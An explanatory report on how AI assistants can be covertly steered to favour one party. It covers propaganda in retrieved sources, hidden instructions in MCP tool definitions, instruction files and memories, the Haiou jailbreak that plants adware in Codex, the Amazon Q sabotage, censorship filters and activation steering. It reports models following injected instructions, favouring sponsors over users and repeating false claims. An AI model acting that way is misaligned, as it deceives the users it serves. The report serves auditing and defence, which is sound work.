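Three tests from 2026 cover newer models or other sources. In one, the think tank Demos used articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and separate from the Pravda network. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos drew 50 claims from ten of the articles and put them in English, French and German to models from five companies. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate side of a debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected or refuted the claim in some way. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the total at about 3,000 answers.

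OpenAI objected that the study used a retired model which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has its own agent and checks. These objections are fair if the percentages are treated as a measure of what the public sees. They also mean that a test of the bare model doesn't show how the product behaves, which could be better or worse.

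NewsGuard and the public radio network NPR tested popular chatbots on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly refuted the claims and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, October 2026) reports the most discouraging result. Its questions deliberately covered subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large answered yes. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

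Both answers count towards GDI's main finding, that each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. The models differed in what they did next. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is

```
Claude:   0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%
Mistral:  0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%
```

The percentages in these studies look contradictory mainly because each study counted something different:

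| Test | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 10 chatbots | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 4 chatbots | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 5 models | Endorses it or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, 2 models, data voids only | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | about 70% |
| GDI, the same answers | Presents the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

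These results don't measure how often an ordinary user will meet propaganda, because every test started from known false claims. They agree most closely that chatbots handle famous falsehoods fairly well and do much worse on obscure ones, where one party has written most of what there is to find. A ministry that asks a chatbot to compare two small suppliers is asking about an obscure subject of this kind.

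### Does blocking the sources help?

GDI also tested blocking sites in a small experiment that compared 34 matched pairs of answers from Claude, with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to the answers, which agreed with the false claim in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

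The result is still plausible. NewsGuard had warned that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and copies its claims from elsewhere, so the same claim can survive on a site that isn't blocked. If the ministry blocked A's website, the assistant might still find A's press release on a trade portal. Blocking also does not fill the gap in coverage, and an independent report on the subject might do more good than a longer blocklist.

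### What an auditor can check

The model's weights do not change when A uploads a brochure, a search engine changes its ranking, or WhatsApp edits a help page. Running the model alone with chosen documents shows how it treats them, but not which documents the product would have fetched.

For the ministry's own files, the contractor can save a dated snapshot of the corpus with the ranking settings and the block list, and hash all three. Nobody can save the whole web, so for web searches the system should save each page it fetches, as the model received it. A printout of WhatsApp's help page, for example, would have left out the important sentence.

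A log of the retrieved passages shows what the model read for a particular bid comparison. It should include their order and scores and, ideally, the passages that ranked just below the cutoff. In the earlier example, the report on A's late deliveries came fourth, so only a log that went beyond the top three would include it. The links under an answer are a poor substitute for a log because they can omit sources. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. A log can also overstate what influenced an answer, because a model may read a page and not use it. Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did but drew its answers from fewer state-linked ones.

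The auditor can then ask the same questions with retrieval on and off, and change one lever at a time. Suppose the assistant scores bids out of ten, and the average gap between A and B comes out like this:

| Condition | Score for A minus score for B |
|---|---|
| Retrieval off, bids only | 0.0 |
| Retrieval on | +0.9 |
| Retrieval on, no bonus for recent documents | +0.8 |
| Retrieval on, sentences addressed to the model removed | +0.1 |

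In this invented case, the preference for A comes mostly from instructions in the documents, and the auditor can look for those instructions in the log. If removing them had changed nothing, the auditor would next check whether the preference came from the choice of documents.

The documents may contain good reasons to prefer A, so a gap that appears only with retrieval doesn't prove bias. If swapping the two names throughout the retrieved passages moves the preference to B, the model is responding to what the passages describe and not to A's name. Someone who knows the subject must then judge whether the passages were a fair selection, perhaps by comparing them with the full file.

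Testers also need to ask each question several times. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from reporting no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating as fact that it had.

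## Can tools, memory and agent code hold hidden instructions?

Besides reading documents, the ministry's assistant might search a supplier database, open old contracts and draft the award letter. A model that chooses one action after another like this is an agent. It reads several kinds of text that the official never sees, and any of them could contain an instruction to favour firm A. The scaffold, the program that runs the agent, can also favour A without instructing the model.

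### How an agent works

The scaffold repeats a loop:

```
context_1      =  system prompt + tool definitions + instruction files
                  + memories + request
action_t       ~  P( action | context_t ; W )
result_t       =  run( action_t )
context_(t+1)  =  context_t + action_t + select( result_t ) + reminders
```

Here t is the step number and W is the model's weights. Suppose the official asks which firm delivers on time. The scaffold builds the first context, and the model outputs a tool call, such as a search for A's delivery records. The scaffold runs the search, selects the part of the result that will fit, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs an answer. Ordinary code carries out every line except the second, which the model computes.

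The official usually sees the request and the final answer. Much of the remaining text comes from other people or programs:

| Text | Who usually writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The scaffold's developer or an outside server | At the start |
| Instruction files | The user, a colleague or the author of an add-on | At the start |
| Stored memories | The agent, in earlier sessions | When they seem relevant |
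| Messages from other agents | Another model | During the task |
| Reminders | The scaffold's developer | During the task |

A tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose between tools, so their wording can affect which database it searches. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites experiments in which certain fields in a definition made models favour one tool even when a trusted alternative was available. If A's trade association ran one of the databases, a definition that steered the model towards it could help A without anyone mentioning A.

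Instruction files contain standing advice about a project or a user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, according to Check Point Research (2026). The file works much like a system prompt, but anyone who can edit the project folder can change it.

During a long task, the scaffold may insert reminders, such as one to keep applying the ministry's scoring rules. An auditor who reads only the opening context would miss a reminder inserted at the twentieth step. When a task involves several agents, one might summarise each bid and another compare the summaries. If the first agent's instructions tell it to leave out A's late deliveries, the second will compare the bids fairly, but from summaries slanted in A's favour.

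### Tool definitions from outside servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets an agent use tools that run on someone else's server. The scaffold requests a list of tools from the server, copies their definitions into the model's context, and sends the server any calls the model makes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

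If a ministry employee reads and approves a server's tool definitions in March, the server's owner can still rewrite them in April, and the model will read the new text the next time the scaffold fetches the list. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reports that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a definition is unchanged, and that client programs did not alert users to changes. The protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, but the announcement goes to software and comes from the server that the ministry would want to check.

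Tool labels also offer little protection. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so client programs must treat labels from untrusted servers as hints.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made tool lists somewhat easier to audit. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server's list no longer varies between connections, so an auditor who connects separately should receive the same definitions as the ministry. A dishonest operator could still break this rule. Client programs are supposed to identify themselves with every request, which might let a server recognise the auditor's software and send it a different list.

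Servers change often. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every entry in the official public registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. About 51% of those had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 41% had made at least one silent change, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these were rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client program can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

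The census covers only what servers advertise in the registry, which doesn't store tool definitions, so the census can't measure how often owners rewrite the text that models read.

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool definitions containing overt instructions to the model, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or hide an action from the user. The search found none. But it had recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it could not have found a bad definition in the rest. With no cases among n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is

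```
upper limit = z² / (n + z²),   z = 1.96

n = 14,353:   0.027%
n =  4,238:   0.091%
```

Overt tampering seems rare by either figure, but a covert loyalty would probably be less obvious. For example, a definition that merely described the trade association's database as the most reliable source would not have matched any of the search patterns.

### An advertisement in Codex's instructions

The clearest documented case of an agent with hidden commercial instructions involves Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a free add-on called Haiou. *Prompt Adware* (2026), by the security company Check Point, uses this case to illustrate "prompt adware", which it defines as persistent changes to an agent's trusted instructions for commercial or similar purposes.

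Haiou is mainly a jailbreak that gets Codex past its safety restrictions, but it also adds an instruction to the file that Codex reads as its global instructions. Codex then includes an advertisement in its reply to greetings such as "hi" or "are you there?". The advertisement is for a gateway, a service that passes requests between an app and a language model. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026), the advertised website belongs to Haiou's author. Check Point thinks the author gives Haiou away to find customers for the paid gateway. Some users in mainland China may want such a service because Codex is not officially available there.

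Haiou appeared on GitHub on 10 July 2026. By early November, the repository had 403 stars and 77 copies. These numbers don't show how many people ran Haiou or saw the advertisement. A separate program for configuring Codex also included Haiou.

The instruction was plainly deliberate and had an identifiable beneficiary, the add-on's author. It is less clear whether the instruction was disclosed. The advertisement was visible, and anyone could open the instruction file. But the add-on's GitHub page described a "Chinese technical personality" and a security workflow, and a user who saw the advertisement might have thought that Codex itself was recommending the gateway. Haiou comes close to passing the whole test for a covert loyalty, though it is a crude example in which a fixed list of greetings triggers a fixed advertisement.

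A subtler use of the same mechanism would be harder to notice. It could tilt recommendations or technical advice without the user's knowledge, as Drimel (2026) points out in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*. Drimel, who works at Check Point, says the company found no sign that the gateway was malicious and did not see Haiou steal any corporate information.

The effect of such an instruction depends partly on the model. Haiou's developer seems to have experimented with Claude Code too, but in Check Point's tests Claude Code identified the injected instruction and declined to follow it. Other models may comply more readily when a commercial interest conflicts with the user's. Wu, Liu and colleagues found in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) that most of the models they tested put the company's interest first in many such situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a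 sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

Promotion could also happen through skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular job. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a third-party skill can influence which software packages Claude Code chooses. This was a security company's demonstration, so nobody benefited. In a real case, the chosen package's publisher would be most likely to benefit, and the programmer might never ask why the agent chose it.

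### Sabotage in Amazon Q

In July 2025 someone inserted malicious code into Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. The intruder had obtained an access token with too many permissions, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), and used it to add the code to the extension's public repository. An automatic process then included the code in official release 1.84.0.

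Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the added commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a vulnerability record, the added code was supposed to call Amazon's command-line agent when the extension started, but a syntax error prevented it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

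The tampering was deliberate and undisclosed, but it had no identifiable beneficiary, so it was sabotage rather than a covert loyalty. Someone with the same access could have added an instruction to recommend one company's products, and users might have taken much longer to notice that than missing files. A customer who compared the file with Amazon's release would have found no difference, because the tampered file was the official release.

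An agent's instructions can change even if nobody tampers with the product. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* reports that Codex's command-line version once loaded tool servers listed in a project folder without warning the user, so a programmer could pick up a stranger's tools by copying a project. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a related flaw that let the software behind Amazon Q run commands from a project's configuration files once the user had agreed to trust the project. Neither security flaw favoured anyone, but either could have given a project's author influence over another person's agent.

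### False memories

Many assistants save notes in one session and read them in another. In slightly simplified notation, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes the process like this:

```
M′  =  M ∪ Write( U, M )
y   =  Answer( U′, Retrieve( U′, M′ ) )
```

M is the existing set of memories and U is what the assistant reads today, including any attached documents. The first line adds new notes to the memory. The second produces an answer y to a later question U′, using whichever notes seem relevant. A sentence from a bid could therefore affect a comparison a year later, when the bid is no longer in the context.

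The user need not have asked the agent to remember anything. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four occasions on which agents write to long-term memory:

- An input explicitly tells the agent to save something.
- The system prompt contains a general policy of saving useful information.
- The agent condenses a long history because the context is full or the session is ending.
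- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested whether an outsider could exploit this against personal assistants that handle email. The outsider could send messages but had no other access to the agent or its memory. In one example, an email falsely claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the agent later used the false address. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% later affected what the agents did. Such agents tend to record every interaction, which helps explain the high storage rate.

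Torres and colleagues also built a defence that restricts what an agent may save and screens each memory before the agent uses it. The defence made the attack much less successful and left the agents almost as useful as before.

Researchers planted these memories, so nobody benefited from them. In a real case, the principal would probably be the sender or the sender's employer. Suppose the ministry's assistant read A's bid and saved a note that A had solved its delivery problems. An auditor testing from a blank account would not find the resulting preference for A.

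### Preferences written in ordinary code

Everything described so far reaches the model as text, so it would appear in a record of the context. But the scaffold can also favour a firm through program code that the model never reads.

Suppose the scaffold can search two databases for each firm, one run by a trade association and one where the ministry keeps complaints. To save time, the scaffold searches the association's database first and searches the ministry's only if it has found fewer than five records. A is a member of the association and B isn't.

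| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Association's database | 8 on-time deliveries | Nothing |
| Ministry's database | 3 complaints | 3 complaints |
| What the model reads | 8 on-time deliveries | 3 complaints |

The model recommends A, and its reasoning is honest and sensible given what it has read. If D stands for all the records in both databases, the model's output depends on D only through what the code selects:

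```
output ~ P( y | select(D) ; W )
```

If two rules select the same records, the model will produce the same reasoning and answers with the same probabilities, even if one programmer wanted to help A and the other only wanted to save time. Examining the weights or reading the model's reasoning therefore can't reveal which rule the scaffold used or why the programmer wrote it. The model's reasoning might mention that it received no complaints about A, but the model has no way to determine whether there were none or the code never looked for them.

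Many routine choices can have this effect, including the order in which the scaffold searches sources, how long it waits for a slow server, and how much of a long result it keeps. Someone who wanted to help A could defend such a rule as ordinary engineering, so evidence of intent would have to come from something other than the rule itself, such as a message asking for it.

Other companies' code can also interfere. Drimel mentions academic research on LLM gateways other than the one Haiou advertised. Some of those gateways inserted their own tool calls.

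### What can be checked

The ministry can pin its tool definitions by saving the text that an employee approved and having the scaffold compare each new copy with it. If anything has changed, the scaffold stops using the tool until someone has read the old and new versions side by side. Kraishan recommends that client programs also pin the server's host and its software packages, and that registries require the user to consent again before a server changes host.

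Software packages need fixed versions for the same reason. Dataconomy reports on an Android app that always fetched the latest version of a package, and so downloaded code that copied users' Codex login tokens. The theft happened in ordinary code, so examining a model could not have revealed it.

Pinning a tool's definition doesn't stop the server's owner from changing what the tool does. To catch such a change, the auditor can regularly send the server test queries with known answers. For example, if the ministry knows of three complaints about A, a search should return all three.

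The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This is useful when an agent is about to send an award letter. It protects much less against a slant in the agent's searches, because the official sees the same request to search supplier records whichever database the agent has chosen.

For the scaffold's code, reviewers can start by searching for the names of firms and people. They should then read the parts that order, shorten or discard results, since a rule can help A without naming it. The auditor can also test the selection step without running the model, by swapping the two firms' names throughout the databases and checking whether

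```
select( swap(D) ) = swap( select(D) )
```

Code that deletes complaints about A by name fails this test, but the time-saving rule in the table passes it. After the swap, B has the eight good records in the association's database, so B gets the advantage. The auditor should therefore also compare the records the model read with those available. Before the swap, the model read all three complaints about B and none of the three about A, which is a good reason to change the rule whatever its author intended.

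Both comparisons require complete logs. The scaffold should save the full context at every step, what each tool returned before the code selected from it, and where each memory came from. In the example, even complete records of the context and the tools' results would leave out the complaints about A, because the scaffold never requested them. The log therefore also has to list the searches the scaffold skipped and the rule that caused it to skip them.

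A scaffold that someone has tampered with might keep a false log. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes it easier to keep an independent record. Requests sent over the web must now have headers that identify what they are calling (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A checkpoint on the ministry's own network can therefore count the calls without reading their contents. If the scaffold's log shows a search of the complaints database and the checkpoint has no record of one, the auditor should find out why.

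## What can layers that rewrite questions or remove answers do?

Even if the scaffold selects records fairly and the model weighs the bids honestly, the official may read something other than what the model wrote. Software in front of the model can rewrite the question, and software behind it can block, replace or delete the answer. In symbols:

```
what the official reads  =  f( y ),     y ~ P( y | s, r(u) ; W )
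```

Here u is what the official typed, r is the rewriting layer, s is the rest of the context, W is the weights and f is the output filter. If r or f favours firm A, the product favours A, even when the model is impartial on every question it receives.

### How the layers work

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a word or combination of words on a list. A classifier is more flexible. It is usually a small model, trained on labelled examples, that scores each text and blocks any that score above a threshold. An operator can also have a second language model judge the text against written rules, or rewrite it.

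Products often combine these methods. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes five safeguards around an image generator: refusals by ChatGPT, a classifier for users' messages, blocklists, a rewriting step and a classifier for the finished images.

Most of this software runs on the operator's or developer's servers, but the last step can happen in the user's browser. Many services shorten the wait by sending an answer while the model is still writing it. If the filter blocks the answer partway through, the user sees the text appear and then vanish.

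### Rewriting in image generators

When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, it had GPT-4 rewrite users' requests before they reached the image generator. GPT-4 added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. In an early trial, the people in the pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people when the user hadn't described them.

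OpenAI made this change at launch by editing GPT-4's system prompt. Adding a second rewriting model scored 75.3 or 77.1 on OpenAI's tests, against 64.0 for the system prompt alone, but OpenAI chose the simpler design partly for speed. The rewriting layer's rules were therefore written in ordinary sentences and were as easy to edit as any other system prompt.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. The Decoder reports that in a Berkeley experiment with 1,891 participants, automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over its predecessor by nearly 58%. The rewriting was not a covert loyalty, because OpenAI disclosed it and it served no principal. But a rule that replaced every brand name except one with a generic term would be a hidden advertisement.

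Google's Gemini app had a similar problem in February 2024. Users complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped the app from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, confirmed that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense, and that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended.

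A common explanation is that Gemini added words about ethnicity to users' prompts before passing them to Imagen 2, the separate image model behind the feature. This fits the pictures well, but it is an inference. Raghavan doesn't mention rewriting, and "tuning" could also mean further training. The text that Imagen 2 received would have shown whether prompts were rewritten, but users saw only the pictures.

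Some developers can see the rewritten prompt. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, its cloud service rewrote every DALL-E 3 prompt by default and returned the new wording in a field called revised_prompt. According to the 2026 version, DALL-E 3 deployments no longer work, and the field is available only for models that support it. The field goes to the developer's software, so users see the new wording only if the app displays it.

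Less is known about text assistants. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) concludes from earlier research that ChatGPT's website appears to run both the prompt and the answer through a separate moderation model. In mid-2025, OpenAI offered two versions of that model, the older from July 2024. A developer can therefore update a filter on a different schedule from the model it checks.

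### Answers that disappear

The best-documented output filters are in Chinese chatbots. For *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) asked DeepSeek's app in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The app produced a 662-word analysis, deleted it seconds later and displayed "Let's talk about something else". It did the same with a 677-word answer about the camps in Xinjiang that used the term "mass detention". Asked in Chinese, it called the camps vocational training centres, and that answer stayed on the screen. The English answers show that the model could write text that the service then removed, whereas the Chinese answer already followed the government's line.

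In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five services 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They recorded the data that reached their browser and compared it with what the browser displayed (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026).

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
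|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

All five services blocked some questions before the model answered and some answers after it had started writing. Three also blocked requests after a web search returned results. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content warning. Baidu's service also sent complete answers, but the browser displayed only a fragment.

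Blocks on questions were very consistent. Except at Baidu, a question blocked once was blocked all five times. Blocks on answers depended on what the model happened to write, and only 29 of 349 affected questions lost their answer every time. An auditor therefore has to repeat each question. If a filter removes an answer with probability p, the chance of noticing it in n attempts is

```
P(at least one block) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

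p = 0.2:    n = 1:  20%      n = 5:  67%      n = 20:  99%
```

### Is the refusal in the weights or the service?

CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes a test of nine models in which the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of politically sensitive questions and the Western models refused at most 3%. These rates don't show which part of the system refused. An auditor can find out by comparing the hosted service with the same weights running elsewhere.

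Early comparisons often used different weights. Fortune (2025) found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre that the online service censored. But the laptop version was a much smaller Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to incorporate R1's knowledge, so the difference could have come from the model, the service or both.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the full R1 censors some subjects even on a private machine, where DeepSeek's filters can't interfere. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, after removing any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. R1 gave a stock pro-China answer to 97.3% of these prompts and refused the rest outright, in both cases without its usual reasoning. Because they kept only prompts that R1 censored, the total doesn't show how often it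 censors political questions.

DeepSeek's service thus had censorship in both its filters and its model. In the 1,200 requests that Ablove and colleagues sent to the hosted V3 model, the filters intervened 230 times, and the model itself produced a stock refusal 36 times. R1 gives a refusal with the same wording when it runs privately, which supports the view that the refusal comes from training. The count of 36 probably understates the model's share of the censorship, because the model can't refuse a question that a filter has already blocked, and slanted answers don't count as refusals.

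The clearest evidence of a filter outside the weights comes from Spörer (2026), *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, which tested models on routine questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them as "high risk" when they were sent through the API of its developer, Moonshot. It answered all 20 when the identical requests went through another company's proxy to the same Moonshot machines. The model was presumably the same on both routes, so the refusals came from the API.

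The blocked questions were about topics such as revenue, but the passages attached to them contained sensitive text. Eight concerned the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. Another six concerned Nintendo, and it is unclear why they were blocked. Three DeepSeek models also refused five questions about Kweichow Moutai through DeepSeek's own API. Such refusals were rare, at 18 of 23,736 attempts in the final data for eight Chinese models, but they were concentrated on a few companies. If B's bid quoted a politician and the quotation triggered a block, the ministry's assistant might return an error for B and a full assessment for A, even though nobody intended to favor A.

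However, filters can't explain all censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the open-weight Qwen3-8B censored 74% of a set of adversarial prompts. Across nine open-weight models, slanted answers were far more common than refusals. One model gave a strongly pro-government account of Tiananmen but a neutral one of the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls a refusal "hard censorship" and the silent omission of a viewpoint "soft censorship". Soft censorship is harder to notice because the user still gets an answer.

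The location of a restriction affects who is exposed to it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction in a provider's serving stack applies only to that provider's service, whereas one in the weights goes with every copy of the model. The paper's tests can't tell the two apart. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that open weights make it easier to tell them apart and that outsiders can't do so for closed models.

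These filters are only partly covert. China's public rules for AI services require them to "uphold the core socialist values", but the services' detailed rules are not public, and a blocked user may get no explanation. When DeepSeek blocks a question, the screen doesn't show that a filter did it, and Ablove and colleagues had to examine the network traffic to tell the block from a refusal by the model.

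### What a filter can express

A filter rule that withholds criticism of firm A applies to every user and keeps working after the contractor replaces the model. But an ordinary filter checks one text at a time and can't plan. It can't detect that A's bid is weak on price and then suggest that the ministry give more weight to experience.

Deleting answers can still change a recommendation if the system requests a new draft after each deletion. Suppose the model considers A and B equally good, so it recommends each in half its drafts. The filter rejects any draft that mentions A's late deliveries, and the system requests another.

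| | Recommend A | Recommend B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Mention A's late deliveries | 10 | 40 |
| Pass the filter | 40 | 10 |

The official now sees a recommendation for A 80% of the time, although the filter contains no rule about recommendations. The same thing happens if the filter displays an error and the official presses "try again". But a filter can only select from what the model writes, so it can't produce a recommendation for A if no draft contains one.

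Some deployed systems retry when an output is flagged. When a classifier flagged a DALL·E 3 image as racy, the system resubmitted the prompt with a setting that pushed the generator away from such images. Other products send a flagged request to a different model.

A rewriting layer is more flexible because it can add things. It could turn "Which bid is better?" into "Which bid is better, given the importance of an established supplier?" The model would answer the second question honestly, and the official would think the model had answered the first. The layer could also change "three late deliveries" to "some delays" in the model's answer. If a language model does the rewriting, it can tailor each change to help A. The covert loyalty could then be in that model's own weights or system prompt.

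### Safety filters use the same machinery

Most large services filter for disclosed reasons, such as preventing abuse, so finding one of these layers in a product is not evidence of a covert loyalty. *Position* (2026) argues that the methods developers use to make models safe, including filters on training data and rules applied at run time, would work equally well for censorship.

Even a filter that lists a person's name may do so for an innocent reason. OpenAI extended DALL·E 3's blocklist to cover specific public figures to keep the system from making pictures of them. A reviewer who finds a politician's name on such a list should check whether the politician's rivals are also listed and what the rule does when the name appears.

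Liu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to distinguish general caution from political control. They gave models the same request about political activity and changed only the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China, whereas a merely cautious model would be unlikely to treat the countries differently. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would help people organise, even for peaceful rallies supporting the government.

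Word lists are easy to read, but a classifier's rules are in its weights. The training examples determine what it catches. The first version of OpenAI's image classifier caught 1.6% of 64 racy test images, many of which contained only a small offensive area. After OpenAI cleaned the training data, added examples with small offensive areas and made the classifier check several parts of each image, it caught 78.1%. A classifier trained on examples that labelled criticism of A as abuse could learn to block such criticism without A's name appearing on any list.

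The name swap also works on a filter by itself, with matched sentences such as "A delivered late" and "B delivered late":

```
filter's bias = P( blocked | criticism of A ) − P( blocked | same criticism of B )
```

This test is cheap, because the auditor supplies the sentences and doesn't have to wait for the model to write them.

### Four texts to compare

For each bid comparison, the system should save what the official typed, what the model received, what the model wrote and what the official saw.

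| Comparison | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|
| Typed and received | Rewriting, or a block if the model received nothing |
| Written and seen | Deletion, replacement or rewriting of the answer |

The model also receives a system prompt and retrieved passages, so the auditor has to separate these from the official's question. The record should also keep any reasoning separate from the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found sensitive terms in R1's reasoning that were missing from its final answers, and attributed the omission to the model. An auditor who compared the reasoning only with the answer shown on screen might wrongly blame a filter for the missing terms.

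An outsider can do part of this by recording the traffic to a browser, but only if the server sends the text before blocking it. The ministry should therefore require the contractor to keep all four texts and the version of every word list, classifier, threshold and rewriting prompt in use.

The auditor should use the same route and languages as the ministry. If Spörer had tested Kimi K2.6 only through the proxy, the results would have shown no refusals. Ablove and colleagues found that three services blocked largely different questions in English and Chinese. The record must also include rejected drafts. In the two-bid example, a log of only the final answers would show the model recommending A four times out of five, and the auditor might attribute this to the weights.

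## Can a model be steered while it runs, without changing its weights or its prompt?

Whoever runs a model can change its answers without changing its weights or its prompt. To produce each token, the model calculates a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Software on the same machine can alter these activations or the final scores used to pick the token. A log of what the ministry's assistant received and wrote would not record either change.

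The contractor can alter the activations if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The blogger Goedecke points out that API customers have no access to a model's activations, so if the contractor uses a model through an API, only the developer can alter them.

### Activation steering

At each layer of the model, a list of thousands of numbers, h, represents the text so far. To find the direction in which a trait such as formality changes h, researchers run the model on texts with the trait and texts without it, and subtract one average from the other. They then add some multiple of the result while the model is running:

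```
v  =  mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)
h  →  h + αv
```

Suppose h has only two numbers and averages (3, 1) over formal texts and (1, 1) over casual ones. Then v is (2, 0), and with α = 0.5, an activation of (1.5, 4) becomes (2.5, 4).

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value suppresses the trait. A value that is too large damages the output, probably because it produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. As the strength increased, most traits became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the answers steadily became less coherent and relevant.

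Changing α can also change which behavior a vector produces, not just how strong that behavior is. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model to a different task at each of four strengths. An auditor who tests a vector at one strength may therefore learn little about its effect at another.

A similar change can be made in the weights. GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to steering whose strength depends on the text. A hash of the weights would reveal the edit but not the equivalent steering.

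### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering was in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. They increased its activation and let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

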